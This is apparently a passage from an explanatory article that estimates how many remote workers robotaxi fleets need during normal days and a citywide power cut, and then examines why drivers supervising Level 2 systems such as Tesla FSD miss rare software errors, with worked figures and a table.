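Assuming 1,500 cars on the road is reasonable, since at an average of 16 mph they would cover about four million miles a week. On an ordinary day they send 25 requests a minute. Each request takes a worker one minute, so 25 workers are busy on average.

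Requests arrive unevenly, so exactly 25 workers would quickly fall behind. By a standard call-centre formula, about a quarter of requests would have to wait with 30 workers and about 4% with 35, so a staff of 70 would be ample.

Suppose a power cut hits one city and its 600 cars request help ten times as often as usual. They send 100 requests a minute and the cars elsewhere send 15, enough to keep 115 people busy. To keep the share of requests that wait at about a quarter, the company would need around 125 workers, more than four times as many as on an ordinary day. If the scenes were also so confusing that each request took two minutes, 230 people would be busy.

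With only 70 workers, a queue builds until each request takes about 4.7 minutes, including the time to answer it. At any moment, about 260 of the 600 cars in the affected city would be stopped. If the staff take requests in the order they arrive, about 65 cars would also be stopped in cities that still have power, compared with 15 on an ordinary day. A shared pool of workers is efficient in normal conditions, but an emergency in one city can delay cars in others.

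The result depends heavily on the assumed request rate. In this example, one request per hour is about one every 16 miles. If the cars needed an answer once every 100 miles, even the power cut would keep only 18 workers busy. The backlog during San Francisco's December 2025 blackout shows that real requests can exceed what staff can answer.

Waymo says its requests per mile have fallen materially as the software has improved. That rate needs to keep falling, because the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November, according to Rivers. At that size, each car would have to send requests about a third less often to keep the remote staff's workload the same.

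Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will handle a peak by calling in more people, transferring work to another centre or offering fewer robotaxis. Taking cars off the road helps most before they get stuck. A worker could also answer a question once for every car in a district, such as whether the traffic lights are out, but each car would still have to judge the situation at its own junction.

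### The supervising driver

A remote assistant waits for a request from the vehicle, but a driver supervising a Level 2 system has to notice failures that the software hasn't detected. As the software improves, these failures become rarer, so the driver gets less practice at catching them and has less reason to expect them.

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of them after half an hour. Similar failures have happened in cars. In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, the supervising driver had been distracted by her phone. Federal investigators also faulted Uber for doing too little about complacency among its test drivers.

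Better software can therefore make the car and driver together less safe, but only within limits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and the driver misses 1% of them, so one gets through every 10,000 miles. Now suppose the software becomes 25 times better, the improvement Tesla claims for version 15 of FSD.

| Share of mistakes the driver now misses | Miles between missed mistakes |
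|---|---|
| 1% | 250,000 |
| 10% | 25,000 |
| 25% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 |

If the driver misses 25% of the software's errors, the car is no safer than before the software improved, and at 50% it is twice as dangerous. But if the software had become more than 100 times better, the car would be safer than before even if the driver caught no errors. The risk is greatest when the software is good enough for drivers to relax but not good enough to drive alone.

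To find out where real drivers fall in this table, researchers could stage the same failure for drivers who have used a system for a day and for drivers who have used it for months without trouble. They would need to measure how often each group responds in time and where the drivers are looking.

The driver may also have very little time to intervene. In its investigation of FSD's traffic violations, NHTSA notes that they seem to occur most often at intersections. Suppose a car wrongly accelerates from a red light at 2 m/s² and the first crossing lane begins 5 metres ahead. The car enters that lane after about 2.2 seconds. A driver who brakes hard after one second stops it within about 1.3 metres of where it started, but if the driver takes 2.5 seconds to brake, the car is already in the lane.

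Even an attentive driver loses some of this time deciding whether the car is making a mistake. Unlike someone driving manually, a supervisor has to infer what the car is about to do from its movement. A car that pulls away wrongly looks at first just like one that has correctly detected a gap.

A camera that tracks the driver's eyes can detect when the driver is looking at a phone. It is much less useful when the driver is looking at a red light and assumes the car has detected it too.
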